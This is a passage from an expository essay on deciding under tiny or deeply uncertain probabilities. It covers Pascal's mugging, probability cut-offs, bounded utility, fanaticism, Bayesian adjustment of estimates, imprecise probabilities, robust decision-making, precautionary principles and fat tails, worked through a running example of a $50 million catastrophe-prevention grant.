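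It is also hard to decide what counts as one outcome. A catastrophe that kills about a million people could kill 1,000,003 or 998,641, and each exact death toll has a tiny probability. Someone who ignored every outcome with a probability below the cut-off might ignore the whole catastrophe or count it in full, depending on how finely they described it. Beckstead and Thomas propose a solution they call tail discounting. It ranks an act's possible outcomes from worst to best, then sets aside the worst outcomes that together have a probability below the cut-off, and does the same with the best. The outcomes set aside are used only to break ties.

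It also matters whether a decision-maker groups separate hazards together. Suppose the cut-off is just above 1 in 100,000, and the world faces ten thousand independent hazards that each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of striking. A ministry that considered them one at a time would ignore them all, yet the chance that at least one strikes is 9.5%. The pedestrian who never looks before crossing has the same problem on a smaller scale. Tail discounting would deal with it if the ministry considered all the hazards together, but ministries seldom consider so many at once.

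Under Buffon's limit, whether a programme gets funded can depend on how much each funder contributes. The $50 million programme from the earlier example has a 1 in 2,000 chance of averting a catastrophe. This is above the limit, so a funder who applied the limit to the programme's effect would calculate its expected value as usual. If ten funders shared the cost equally and each claimed a tenth of the effect, each would have a 1 in 20,000 chance of making the difference, which is below the limit, and all ten would refuse.

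Any cut-off also treats nearly identical probabilities very differently. According to Beckstead and Thomas, tail discounting implies that a chance of creating 10⁸⁰ good lives, if it falls just below the cut-off, is no better than a very slightly greater chance (by two trillionths of a percent) of creating one. And with a cut-off of 0.00001, a 0.000011 chance of a sufficiently large payoff would still be better than any certain good. Someone who thinks it absurd for Pascal to pay at a probability of 0.00001 would hardly find it more sensible at 0.000011.

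### Putting a ceiling on value

Many economists avoid the mugging by putting an upper limit on utility. Suppose a funder values saving n lives at n / (n + 10 million). The value rises with every life saved but never reaches 1. Saving one person for certain is worth about one ten-millionth on this scale. A gamble with less than a 1 in 10 million chance of success is therefore worth less than that one life, however many people it might save. The funder would reject the offer from Bostrom's mugger, which has a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of success. The limit barely lowers the value of the grant in the example. A 1 in 2,000 chance of saving a million people is worth as much as saving about 455 people for certain, compared with 500 if every life counts equally.

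With larger numbers, this funder would rather save ten billion people for certain than have a 99.8% chance of saving a trillion or any larger number. If it measured deaths the same way, it would prefer a 99.9% chance of a trillion deaths to the certainty of ten billion. Beckstead and Thomas are especially sceptical of a limit on how bad things can get, because extra years of a bad life do not seem to become less bad as they add up. The funder could replace the 10 million in its formula with 10 quadrillion to behave sensibly about any disaster that could happen on Earth. But then chances almost as small as 1 in 10 quadrillion could again outweigh a life, and the mugger could exploit the funder again.

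A ceiling on value can also make remote events relevant to decisions here. If the universe's total value is already close to the ceiling, nothing anyone does can improve it much. Beckstead and Thomas consider greatly improving the lives of the hundreds of millions of people now in extreme poverty. They find it implausible that great things happening in other galaxies long ago could make this improvement trivial in value.

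A person who accepts a ceiling on value may still favor policies that are very unlikely to help. Beckstead and Thomas describe a Utopia whose historians are almost certain that past generations lived equally well, though they cannot rule out a conspiracy to hide a terrible past. The Utopians can choose a policy that would modestly benefit everyone alive if the official history is true, or one that would benefit only a few people, and only if the conspiracy theory is true. The second policy can be better, because if the official history is true, the world is already close to the ceiling and the first policy could add little value.

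### The devil's trades

Cut-offs and ceilings both involve refusing a trade that looks good, and Beckstead and Thomas show that anyone who wants to resist the mugger and keep their preferences in a consistent order must refuse some such trade. They imagine a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket worth ten years, with a 99.9% chance of working. He then offers a hundred years at 99.9% of that probability, and so on. After 50,000 trades, the person holds a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and dies that night. If each trade instead keeps 99% of the probability, the chance falls to about 0.004% after only 1,000 trades.

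Each new ticket looks better than the last, since a tenfold reward seems well worth a tiny extra risk. Someone who accepts every trade will give up any certain good for an extremely small chance of something sufficiently better. Beckstead and Thomas call this recklessness, which is nearly the same as what Wilkinson and others call fanaticism. Someone who stops partway is timid, because at that point no increase in the reward would make up for a slightly lower probability. The only other alternative is intransitive preferences, where each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first.

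People make both kinds of error in ordinary life. In *Summary*, a plain-language account of the paper, Francis calls it unreasonably timid to stay at home and run out of toilet paper because a car might hit you on the way to the shops. It would be reckless to borrow £20,000 from a loan shark for a party because your lottery ticket might win tomorrow. These examples show why neither extreme is attractive, though they do not settle where to stop trading with the devil.

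Beckstead and Thomas give an example in which refusing a trade seems harmful even when much is already at stake. A mechanism has a 10% chance of being triggered and would then save 1,000 lives. An engineer offers a new version that saves 10,000 lives when triggered, except that 1% of the time it malfunctions and saves only 999. This seems clearly better. The next version saves 100,000, or 998 if it malfunctions. After a thousand such improvements, the mechanism has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives and saves nobody if it malfunctions. A timid funder may have to say that this is no better than the original. If so, the funder must reject at least one improvement that risked a single life for an almost certain tenfold gain.

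Accepting every trade also causes problems. If a person prefers a tiny chance of a sufficiently long finite life to any certain number of years, they should like the same chance of an infinite life at least as much. Infinite payoffs would then dominate every decision. Beckstead and Thomas imagine distant descendants who are almost sure that infinite value is impossible, and who must choose between building a wonderful but finite utopia and searching for a way to achieve infinite value. Following this reasoning, they would probably spend nearly everything on the search, even as they became more and more certain that it would fail.

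People who are unsure which theory is right may still end up with reckless preferences. Beckstead and Thomas show that if people treat doubts about ethics as they treat doubts about facts, and maximise expected utility across the theories they find possible, then, given one further plausible condition, anyone with any credence in a reckless theory must have reckless preferences. People can avoid this by acting only on the theory they think most likely, but then they ignore all the others.

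### Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism

Few philosophers have defended fanaticism for its own sake, and most who accept it do so because expected value theory requires it. Wilkinson argues for it without assuming that theory. In his main example, a donor can give $2,000 to a malaria charity, which would certainly save one life, or to speculative research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. The research has a tiny chance of leading to infinitely many blissful lives. Wilkinson thinks it is the better option, even if that chance is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰.

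He knows that this sounds absurd, but doubts that our sense of absurdity is reliable here. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in a million. In others, many people judged an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm to be no worse than a safe one, and subjects would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. These results weaken the appeal to intuition, but they show people giving too little weight to chances of 1%, which falls well short of showing that people should give weight to chances of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰.

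Wilkinson also argues for scale independence, the principle that the ranking of two gambles should stay the same if the value of every outcome in both is multiplied by the same positive number. The funder with the ceiling violates this principle. The funder would choose a 50% chance of saving three people over saving one for certain, but would choose saving ten billion for certain over a 50% chance of saving thirty billion. Someone who rejects fanaticism but keeps scale independence has to accept that a minute difference in probability can outweigh any difference in value, as it does with cut-offs.

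One of his arguments uses the ancient Indus Valley civilisation, about which historians know little. Suppose a donor rejects fanaticism and would rather save one life for certain than have a one-in-a-million chance of saving any number of lives. The donor cares about the total value of all history, but is unsure how much good or bad the Indus Valley contained. Saving one life raises every possible total by one, which barely changes the chance of reaching any given total if the possible totals are spread over many millions. The gamble has a one-in-a-million chance of raising the total by an enormous amount. If the donor's uncertainty is wide enough and has the right shape, the gamble gives at least as good a chance of reaching any given total, and a better chance of reaching some. The principle of stochastic dominance, which nearly every theory of choice includes, then requires the donor to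 take the gamble.

Yet this donor also knows that years of archaeology would reverse the decision, whatever the archaeologists found. Once the donor knew the exact value of the Indus Valley, that value would be a constant added to both options, and the certain rescue would be better again. Wilkinson finds it deeply irrational to prefer the gamble while knowing that any discovery would change one's mind. He thinks it is better to accept fanaticism and prefer the gamble all along.

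Critics can reject scale independence by holding that a rational person may become more cautious as the stakes rise. Wilkinson replies that moral value has no natural unit, so there is no fixed measure of the stakes for such caution to depend on. The critics then have to hold that some amounts of value are large in themselves, which seems a smaller concession than paying Pascal's mugger.

Fanatics face their own version of the Indus Valley problem. The St Petersburg gamble pays 2 units of value with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on indefinitely. Each possible prize adds one unit to the expected value, so the expected value is infinite even though every prize is finite. Beckstead and Thomas consider two independent tickets for this gamble, which are equally good before the draw. Whatever the second ticket paid, its owner would want to exchange the winnings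 for the still-undrawn first ticket. So the fanatic also knows in advance that any discovery would lead to a change of mind. The philosopher Jeffrey Sanford Russell has generalized the point by showing that the unrestricted principle behind the Indus Valley argument is inconsistent with fanaticism, although narrower versions can still support it. This leaves Wilkinson with the weaker claim that the alternatives to fanaticism are at least as strange.

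### Estimates that are probably wrong

Someone can refuse to pay the mugger without taking a side on any of this. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that the trouble with many impressive calculations is that they are unreliable. In *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally (Even When They're Unbiased)*, a blog post of August 2011, he treated an estimate of how much good a donation does as a measurement that comes with an error. Before seeing the estimate, a donor already has a prior, meaning an expectation of how much good such donations usually do. If the prior and the error both follow the normal distribution, or bell curve, and the prior has a mean of zero, Bayes' rule for combining them gives:

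Adjusted value = estimate × prior variance / (prior variance + error variance)

The variance is the square of the standard deviation, which measures how widely values are spread. Suppose the prior has a standard deviation of 1, so that about two-thirds of donations have a value between −1 and 1. A charity estimates the value of a donation at 100, with an error whose standard deviation is 10. The adjusted value is 100 × 1 / (1 + 100), or about 1. The donation still looks better than most, but its value is only about a hundredth of the charity's estimate. The result depends heavily on the quality of the evidence.

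| Estimate | Standard deviation of the error | Adjusted value |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 50 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 |

In the last two rows, the error is as large as the estimate, and the bigger claim gets the smaller value. This is Karnofsky's answer to the mugger, who can keep adding zeros to his promise but offers no more evidence for it. Unlike a cut-off, the rule preserves nearly all of the estimated value of a precaution that prevents one crash in a million flights, if the airline has good statistics. A speculative estimate can also recover its value if better evidence comes in.

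Critics complained that such a prior implies that it is practically impossible for any action to affect the whole future, and that nobody is entitled to be so confident. Karnofsky replied that his prior concerns how good an action is compared with other actions, and does not imply an extremely low probability for any particular event. If a calculation makes one project look a trillion times better than another, it may overstate the chance of success. It may also undervalue the other project, since helping a person now can have far-reaching effects. He added that the possibility of a vast benefit does not count against a charity. He thought a charity working on existential risk deserves support if it makes a strong overall case for its likely impact, and does not rely only on the argument that even a tiny chance of success would be worth a great deal.

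The more damaging objection is that the result depends on the assumed normal prior. A normal distribution has very thin tails. With a standard deviation of 1, it gives a value above 100 a probability of less than 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰, so almost any error is a more likely explanation of the charity's figure. The Cauchy distribution is also bell-shaped but has much thicker tails. With a scale of 1, it gives a value above 100 a probability of about 1 in 300. For the same estimate of 100 and the same error, the adjusted value is then about 98 instead of 1.

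A log-normal prior, which measures differences between projects as multiples, gives an intermediate result. Suppose the typical project is worth 1, projects commonly differ from it by a factor of ten, and an estimate may easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. A project estimated at 100 then has a median value of 10 once the prior is taken into account.

The size of the adjustment depends on how common exceptionally good projects are. A funder of vaccines or bed nets can look at how past projects turned out. A funder of research on dangers that have never arisen has no comparable record and must use judgement to choose the shape of the prior. That makes the formula less useful for calculating a precise adjusted value, but it does not justify taking the estimate at face value. To accept the charity's 100 unadjusted, a funder would have to believe that the estimate contains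 no error or that knowledge about other projects provides no useful information.

### The optimizer's curse

A funder who picks the project with the highest estimated value should expect it to fall short of that estimate, even if nobody exaggerates. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler described this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). Suppose ten projects are equally good, and the funder has an unbiased estimate of each one's value, with an error whose standard deviation is 10 units. Some estimates will be too high and others too low, and the highest will on average exceed the project's true value by about 15 units. With a hundred projects, the average excess would be about 25 units.

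The optimizer's curse is worse when some estimates are more speculative than others. If a funder compares fifty well-studied projects whose estimates have a standard error of 1 with fifty speculative ones whose estimates have a standard error of 10, and all the projects are equally good, the highest estimate will be too high by about 2 on average among the well-studied projects and by about 22 among the speculative ones. A funder who ranks the projects by these estimates will almost always choose a speculative one and believe it is far better than any of the well-studied ones.

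Smith and Winkler recommend combining each estimate with a prior before comparing projects, much as Karnofsky does. If the estimates are equally reliable and the projects share a prior, the ranking stays the same, but the funder expects less from the top-ranked project. If some estimates are more reliable than others, the ranking can change. The optimizer's curse therefore does not prove that a speculative grant is a poor choice, but it does make coming first in a long list of rough calculations weaker evidence for the grant than it appears.

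### A risk of 1% or 5%

None of the proposed cut-offs comes close to a risk of 1% or 5%. Even Buffon's relatively high limit is only 0.01%. A person can therefore reject fanaticism and still take precautions against a 1% risk. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Pascal's mugging* notes that people sometimes wrongly apply the term to any case with high stakes, whatever the probability.

A cut-off could still exclude a grant if it applies to the grant's chance of making the difference, which was the probability that mattered in Thornley's story. A donor who provides $5,000 of the $50 million has about a 1 in 20 million chance of doing so. But Yudkowsky has since written that he meant the mugging to cover only cases where the whole effort has a tiny chance of success, not small shares of a large effort. A donor who instead applies the cut-off to extreme outcomes for the world as a whole will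 compare a 1% chance of catastrophe with a 0.95% chance, and both are well above Buffon's limit. According to *Summary*, a digest of a paper by the philosopher Petra Kosonen, discounting small probabilities protects against Pascal's mugging, but she argues that it does not undermine the case for giving priority to the far future.

The objection from weak evidence applies to a 5% risk as much as to a tiny one. If the 5% is somebody's guess about a danger that has never arisen, the evidence might really support 20% or 0.1%. A 5% estimate can be too low by a factor of twenty at most, but it can be too high by any factor. The evidence is even thinner for the programme's supposed effect, which is to lower the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 19% if the hazard arises. If both the 5% and this one-point reduction are ten times too high, the programme saves five lives in expectation instead of 500,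 and the cost per life saved rises from $100,000 to $10 million. At that price, the programme only just meets the standard that US agencies use. A funder who expected errors of that size, or slightly larger ones, could turn it down without taking any view on how to treat a chance of one in a quadrillion.

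## The case for deciding without a single probability

Karnofsky's correction, which reduces doubtful estimates, and a cut-off, which discards small ones, both start from a single number. Many people who study deep uncertainty think that giving a single probability for a danger that has never arisen implies more knowledge than anyone has. A funder who writes down 5% implies that the hazard is more likely than something with a 4% chance and less likely than something with a 6% chance, but the evidence may fit 0.005% just as well.

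The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) uses the example of whether the average global temperature will have risen by more than four degrees by 2080. If someone puts the probability at 0.75, it is hard to see why it should not be 0.7497 or 0.75001. A person with an exact probability must also be able to say whether this warming is more likely, less likely or just as likely as getting at least one head in two tosses of a fair coin, and few people have grounds for any of those answers.

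In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2024) repeats the social theorist Jon Elster's example of a political scientist who could be persuaded to state a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, though hardly anyone would act on it. Sunstein likewise doubts that anyone has a basis for choosing among 10%, 20%, 40% and 60% as the chance that AI will cause horrific harm within fifty years. But he thinks total ignorance of a probability is rare in regulation. More often, officials can say that a probability lies within a range, such as 1% to 5%, but not where in that range it falls.

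### A range instead of a number

Imprecise probability represents such a state of belief with a set of probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the set to a committee whose members each have precise probabilities for everything and revise them in the standard way when evidence comes in. The committee as a whole represents one person's beliefs. In the running example, suppose the members' probabilities that the hazard arises range from 0.005% to 5%.

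A set of probabilities can indicate how much evidence someone has, which a single probability does not. Someone who has watched a coin land heads in half of ten thousand tosses and someone who has never seen the coin may both put the chance of heads at 50%, but the first person's set would be narrow and the second person's wide. The width is only a rough guide, because learning a new fact sometimes makes a set wider.

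Daniel Ellsberg's urn example is the classic argument that reasonable people do not always have single probabilities. The urn holds 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the rest are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first preference implies that red is more likely than blue and the second implies the reverse, so no single set of odds fits both. The choices make sense if people can give blue a range of probabilities. The chance of red is exactly one third and the chance of "blue or yellow" is exactly two thirds, while the chance of blue could be anything from zero to two thirds. But people may instead choose this way because they suspect that whoever offers the bet has rigged the urn. Some experiments have also found the pattern to be less common than textbooks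 suggest.

A funder who uses a range of probabilities can still update it on new evidence. Suppose a laboratory result is twenty times as likely if the hazard is going to arise as it is otherwise. A range of 0.005%–5% would move to about 0.1%–51%. But if the funder had claimed to know nothing and started with a range from 0 to 1, the same result would leave the range unchanged, because it includes probabilities so close to 0 or 1 that the evidence hardly moves them. The method therefore works only for someone willing to rule out some probabilities from the start, and for a danger without precedent, that decision also rests on thin evidence.

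### What different rules do with the same grant

The $50 million programme would cut the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 19% if the hazard arose. At $10 million per life, it has these expected results at the two ends of the range:

| | Hazard 0.005% likely to arise | Hazard 5% likely to arise |
|---|---|---|
| Expected lives saved | 0.5 | 500 |
| Expected loss without the programme | $100 million | $100 billion |
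| Expected loss with the programme, including its cost | $145 million | $95.05 billion |
| Net value of the programme | −$45 million | +$4.95 billion |

The break-even probability is 0.05%. If the whole range of probabilities lay above it, the funder could approve the grant without more information. Sunstein recommends this kind of analysis where it works, and gives the example of a regulation that costs $100 million and has benefits between $150 million and $5 billion. The funder's range includes the break-even probability, so the funder needs a rule for choosing.

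One cautious rule is to prefer an option only if it is better under every probability in the range. For this grant the rule permits either choice, since some committee members would fund the programme and others would refuse. In practice the funder keeps the money and the laboratory gets nothing, although the same rule would give the funder no reason to cancel a programme that was already running. The rule would permit either choice at any cost between $5 million and $5 billion.

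A funder could instead choose the option whose highest expected loss, across the range of probabilities, is lowest. This rule is known as gamma-maximin. The highest expected loss is about $95 billion with the programme and $100 billion without it, so the funder pays for the programme. A funder who compared the worst possible outcomes rather than expected losses would refuse, because a million deaths plus a wasted $50 million is slightly worse than a million deaths alone.

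Iskandar (2026), in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, thinks gamma-maximin suits a payer or regulator who wants a conclusion that holds under every probability the evidence allows. He also warns that it can be very conservative if the set of probabilities is wide or contains extreme members. In this example, the rule amounts to calculating expected value with the highest probability in the range, so one alarmed committee member at 5% decides the matter regardless of what the others think.

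Another option is to minimise the largest regret, meaning the gap between what the funder gets and what it would have got from the best choice under the same probability. The funder's largest regret is $45 million if it pays, at the low end of the range, and $4.95 billion if it refuses, at the high end, so under this rule it should pay. For a yes-or-no grant whose value rises linearly with the probability, the rule gives the same answer as calculating expected value at the midpoint of the range, which is about 2.5%. A funder who adopts the rule to avoid choosing a number has therefore in effect chosen one, mainly by deciding how high the range should go.

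With a different range of probabilities, the rules can give different answers about whether to pay. If it ran only from 0.005% to 0.06%, the highest expected loss would be $1.19 billion with the programme and $1.2 billion without it, so a funder who wanted to minimise that loss would still pay. The largest regret would be $45 million from paying and $10 million from refusing, so a funder who wanted to minimise the largest regret would refuse.

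The philosopher Adam Elga has argued that imprecise probabilities lead people to turn down free money. Suppose somebody has no idea how a coin is biased. One bet loses $10 if the coin lands heads and wins $15 if it lands tails, and a second bet does the opposite. Each bet is favorable under some probabilities of heads and unfavorable under others, so a person who accepts a bet only if it is favorable under all of them may refuse both, even though accepting both guarantees a gain of $5. A funder could make the same mistake by rejecting two grants, one useful only if a hazard appears early and the other only if it appears late.

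The funder can avoid the mistake by considering both grants together, but funders often decide on applications one at a time. Elga has since acknowledged that at least one rule for imprecise probabilities forbids refusing both bets. Other philosophers, including Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele, think it is acceptable for a rule to permit refusing both. The encyclopedia entry adds that even if no good rule existed, the beliefs would not necessarily be at fault, because a person may be unable to compare two options.

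### Belief and Plausibility

Experts who give a probability for an AI catastrophe may be describing their evidence, their ignorance or both. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) proposes a way to separate the two. The method comes from Dempster–Shafer theory, a mathematical theory of evidence from the 1960s and 1970s.

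Lohn imagines a six-sided die with only three sides seen so far, one with a star and two blank. One of the six sides is known to have a star, so the evidence supports a star to a degree of 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief. Two sides are known to be blank, so as many as four could have stars, and the Plausibility of a star is 4/6. Someone asked for the probability of a star might reason from the three visible sides and say 1/3. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 comes from the three unseen sides.

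The same information can be written as a triplet of numbers that add up to one: certainty that the event will happen, certainty that it will not, and ignorance. For the die, these are [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief is the first number, and Plausibility is one minus the second. Lohn calculates the probability by dividing the first number by the sum of the first two, which leaves ignorance out.

An expert who gives a 25% probability of catastrophe could therefore mean very different things:

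| Triplet | Probability | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 25% | 0.001 | 0.997 |

The first expert claims to know everything relevant and thinks the catastrophe probably won't happen. The second has almost no evidence either way and cannot rule it out. A policymaker might want to commission research in the second case but not in the first. To distinguish the two cases, Lohn suggests also asking how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will occur and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

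Converting a triplet to a single probability gives strange results when ignorance is high. An expert with a triplet of [0.001, 0, 0.999] has very little evidence for catastrophe and none against it, yet Lohn's formula gives a probability of 100%. This is a good reason to report the whole triplet, but it also means the formula cannot produce a usable probability in such cases.

Combining experts' estimates is even harder. Lohn gives the example of two experts who assign 15% and 20% to catastrophe. An analyst must first decide whether the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance or certainty that there will be no catastrophe. If they represent certainty, the experts partly conflict, and the analyst needs a rule for handling the conflict. Dempster's rule removes the conflicting part and scales up the rest, while Yager's rule counts it as ignorance.

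| What the remainder represents | Rule | Combined Belief | Combined Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 0.32 | 1 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster's | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager's | 0.03 | 0.32 |

The combined Belief can therefore be higher than either expert's figure, or much lower. Both rules also assume that the experts have independent evidence. If they have read the same articles, Lohn recommends a form of averaging called logarithmic pooling, which gives a result between their two assessments.

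Lohn acknowledges that the different rules can give strange and varied results, and that asking for Belief and Plausibility is still an attempt to quantify the unknowable. Experts have less practice with these quantities than with probabilities and may be worse at estimating them. He says the main purpose is to think and communicate more clearly about risk.

The brief also gives no rule for deciding what to do. A funder who learns that the hazard has a Belief of 0.005% and a Plausibility of 5% of arising has much the same problem as before. Lohn also warns that the two figures do not always work as limits on a probability. He expects high Plausibility to prompt more aggressive policies in some cases, but almost any danger that nobody has studied will have a high Plausibility, so the figure is little help in deciding which to study first.

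### Robust decision-making

In 1982, Argentina occupied the Falkland Islands, and a British naval force took weeks to reach them. During that time, analysts at RAND who distrusted the institute's computer models of combat challenged their colleagues to predict how the war would go. The colleagues declined, saying the models were for insight. Over the following decades, RAND researchers developed a way to use such models without relying on their predictions. They asked which forces would be useful in many of the ways a war might go.

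In robust decision-making, people start with some possible policies and look for the conditions in which each would fail. This reverses the order of an expected-value calculation, in which they first agree on the probabilities and then choose the best policy. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, argues that the search for predictions can be counterproductive and sometimes dangerous. RAND uses the method for water planning, energy and coastal protection, according to its *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025).

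To begin an analysis, the people with a stake in the decision list their aims, the actions available, the uncertainties, and the models that connect actions to results. In the running example, the uncertainties would include the chance that the hazard arises and how many percentage points the programme would take off the chance of catastrophe. Analysts then run the models with many combinations of these values, without treating any combination as the forecast.

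Next, they search the results for combinations in which the policy does badly. For the $50 million grant, they can do this by hand. If the programme cuts the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, it fails to cover its cost when the hazard is less than 0.05% likely to arise. If it cuts the chance by only a tenth of a point, the hazard must be at least 0.5% likely for the programme to cover its cost. People who disagree about the probabilities can still agree on these figures, then discuss whether the unfavourable combinations are realistic.

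The analysts also compare the policies' trade-offs in different futures and try to design better policies, which are often adaptive. A funder might spend $5 million on a small research team, choose in advance which warning signs to watch for, and pay for the rest of the programme if they appear. If the hazard were extremely unlikely, the funder would probably lose $5 million instead of $45 million. If the warning came too late, this plan would do much worse than the full programme. The participants then test the new policy in the same way, and may go back and revise their aims or their list of uncertainties.

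Lempert and David Robalino used an early version of the method to study how to reduce greenhouse gas emissions. They compared four policies: a carbon tax, subsidies for cleaner technology, both together, and neither. Their model had thirty uncertain inputs. They kept 1,611 combinations that reproduced the history of 1950 to 2000 but gave emissions in the middle of the 21st century that differed by up to a factor of ten. The combined policy was robust whether they looked for low regret across a wide range of futures or minimised the largest regret.

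A result of this kind depends on which futures the analysts include. Counting the futures in which a policy succeeds can mislead, and one common test of robustness does something similar. Suppose an analyst tests the $50 million grant at a thousand values between 0.005% and 5%. The grant pays for itself in about 99% of them if the values are evenly spaced, but in only about 67% if each value is a fixed multiple of the one before. Anyone who uses these shares to measure how good the grant is has treated the spacing as a probability distribution. Sunstein makes a similar objection to an old principle that tells people to treat all possibilities as equally likely when they know nothing about them, since ignorance gives no reason to think that they are.

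Robust decision-making is most useful when there are many possible policies and the consequences are too complicated to work out without a model. It helps little with a yes-or-no decision on a single grant, unless the funder can redesign the grant.

### Precaution against catastrophe

Precautionary principles support acting against a possible serious harm without proof that it will occur. The 1992 Rio Declaration contains a weak version, which says that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation. The stronger 1998 Wingspread Declaration calls for precautionary measures even where science has not fully established cause and effect, and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out the potentially harmful activity.

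Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, accepts the weak version of the precautionary principle but argues that the strong version forbids every course of action, including doing nothing. Nuclear power could cause a catastrophe, so the principle seems to forbid it. But a country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal, which contributes to climate change, and the principle seems to forbid that too. Strict testing of new medicines protects people from unsafe drugs but delays drugs that would have saved others. Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they notice only some of the risks.

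Even spending money can carry a risk, because it leaves people poorer, and poorer people tend to be less healthy. Sunstein mentions estimates that one person dies for every $7 million, $15 million or $50 million that regulation costs, although researchers dispute the connection. If the same were true of the $50 million grant, it would cause between one and seven deaths, while at the low end of the probability range it would save only half a life in expectation. A strong precautionary principle would then count against both funding the programme and refusing to fund it.

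In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Steel defends a version of the principle that is meant to avoid this problem. According to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, each version has three parts: how bad the harm must be, how much evidence there must be for it, and what precaution to take. Steel requires a version to be consistent, so it must not also recommend against its own precaution. It should also be efficient, so people should choose the less costly of the precautions that pass this test.

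In the running example, a version of the precautionary principle might apply only to harms that could kill at least 100,000 people by a scientifically plausible mechanism. It would cover the hazard but not the handful of deaths the spending might cause, so it could consistently recommend the grant. Someone still has to set the threshold and decide what counts as plausible, and a different threshold could change the recommendation. This version would also fail if the precaution could itself cause a catastrophe. Critics disagree about whether such problems justify rejecting the principle. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, disputes Martin Peterson's argument that the principle conflicts with other requirements of rational choice and so cannot serve as a decision rule.

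Another defence restricts the principle to cases where people give up little by being cautious. Building on the political philosopher John Rawls, Stephen Gardiner would choose the option with the best worst case if nobody can reliably assign probabilities, the other options could turn out unacceptably badly, and people care little about what they would gain by taking the risk. In his example, one option leads to either $100 or a bullet, and the other to either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Without knowing the odds, it seems foolish to risk being shot for an extra $50. Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic, but Sunstein points out that anyone who dismisses a threat as unrealistic has already judged its probability to some extent.

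In his 2024 article, Sunstein mainly objects that this defence applies only to easy cases. Most serious disputes about catastrophe concern precautions that require large sacrifices. Removing the worst risks from AI would mean giving up large gains in health and income, and deep cuts in emissions would raise energy prices for poor people. A $50 million grant is closer to Gardiner's easy case, because that is a small sum when a million lives may be at stake. But a country that made such a grant for each of a thousand speculative hazards would spend $50 billion, and it would care a great deal about that cost.

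In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) argues for taking precautions against catastrophic worst cases. He gives three grounds: people sometimes underestimate the expected value of catastrophic losses, politicians put off measures whose benefits are distant, and risk differs from uncertainty. The first two are reasons to do the ordinary calculation properly, and only the third is a reason to replace it. In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) calls the rule of eliminating the worst case a terrible idea for regulation in general, but attractive under certain conditions. Sometimes the worst case is likely enough or bad enough that a standard cost–benefit analysis would recommend eliminating it anyway. The rule matters more where nobody can assign probabilities, or where very bad outcomes are not much less likely than moderately bad ones.

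### Fat tails

A probability distribution has a fat tail if probability falls only slowly as outcomes become more extreme. The economist Martin Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that a fat tail can make the expected benefit of guarding against catastrophe infinite, a result he called the dismal theorem.

In his argument, the fat tail comes from uncertainty about the distribution itself. Suppose losses follow a bell curve of unknown width, and there are only a few observations from which to estimate it. The curve might be much wider than the estimate. Averaging over the possible widths gives a distribution in which extreme losses are much more likely than under a bell curve of known width.

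The argument also depends on the value of an extra dollar to people who have lost nearly everything. On one common assumption, a dollar is worth 100 times as much to someone whose consumption has fallen to a tenth of its present level, and 10,000 times as much if it has fallen to a hundredth. Suppose the chance of falling to a tenth is 1 in 100, the chance of falling to a hundredth is 1 in 1,000, and so on. Multiplying each chance by the value of a dollar gives 1, 10, 100 and so on, so the total grows without limit. A society that maximised expected utility would give up almost everything today to have slightly more in the worst futures. With a thin tail, the chances would fall faster than the value of a dollar rose, and the total would be finite.

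William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough and the value of a dollar rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. Someone with such preferences would pay any amount to remove the smallest chance of losing everything, whether from climate change, an asteroid or anything else. People do not behave like this, and a society that did could never decide which catastrophe to spend its money preventing.

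Weitzman recognised that the infinity would disappear if there were a limit to how bad a catastrophe could be. But the answer then depends on the limit. In the example above, the total from the bad futures is 11 if consumption can't fall below a hundredth of its present level, and 111 if it can't fall below a thousandth. Growiec and Prettner's results depended on their subsistence level in much the same way. Weitzman concluded that economists should be less confident in cost–benefit analyses of climate change, and this seems right even if we reject the infinity.

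In the running example, the catastrophe always kills one million people, so the distribution of death tolls has no tail. Suppose instead that it could kill one million, ten million, 100 million or a billion, and that each toll is a tenth as likely as the one before. The expected toll would be about 3.6 million, and the programme would be worth 3.6 times as much. The break-even probability would fall from 0.05% to about 0.014%, which is still inside the funder's range.

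### When the work might do harm

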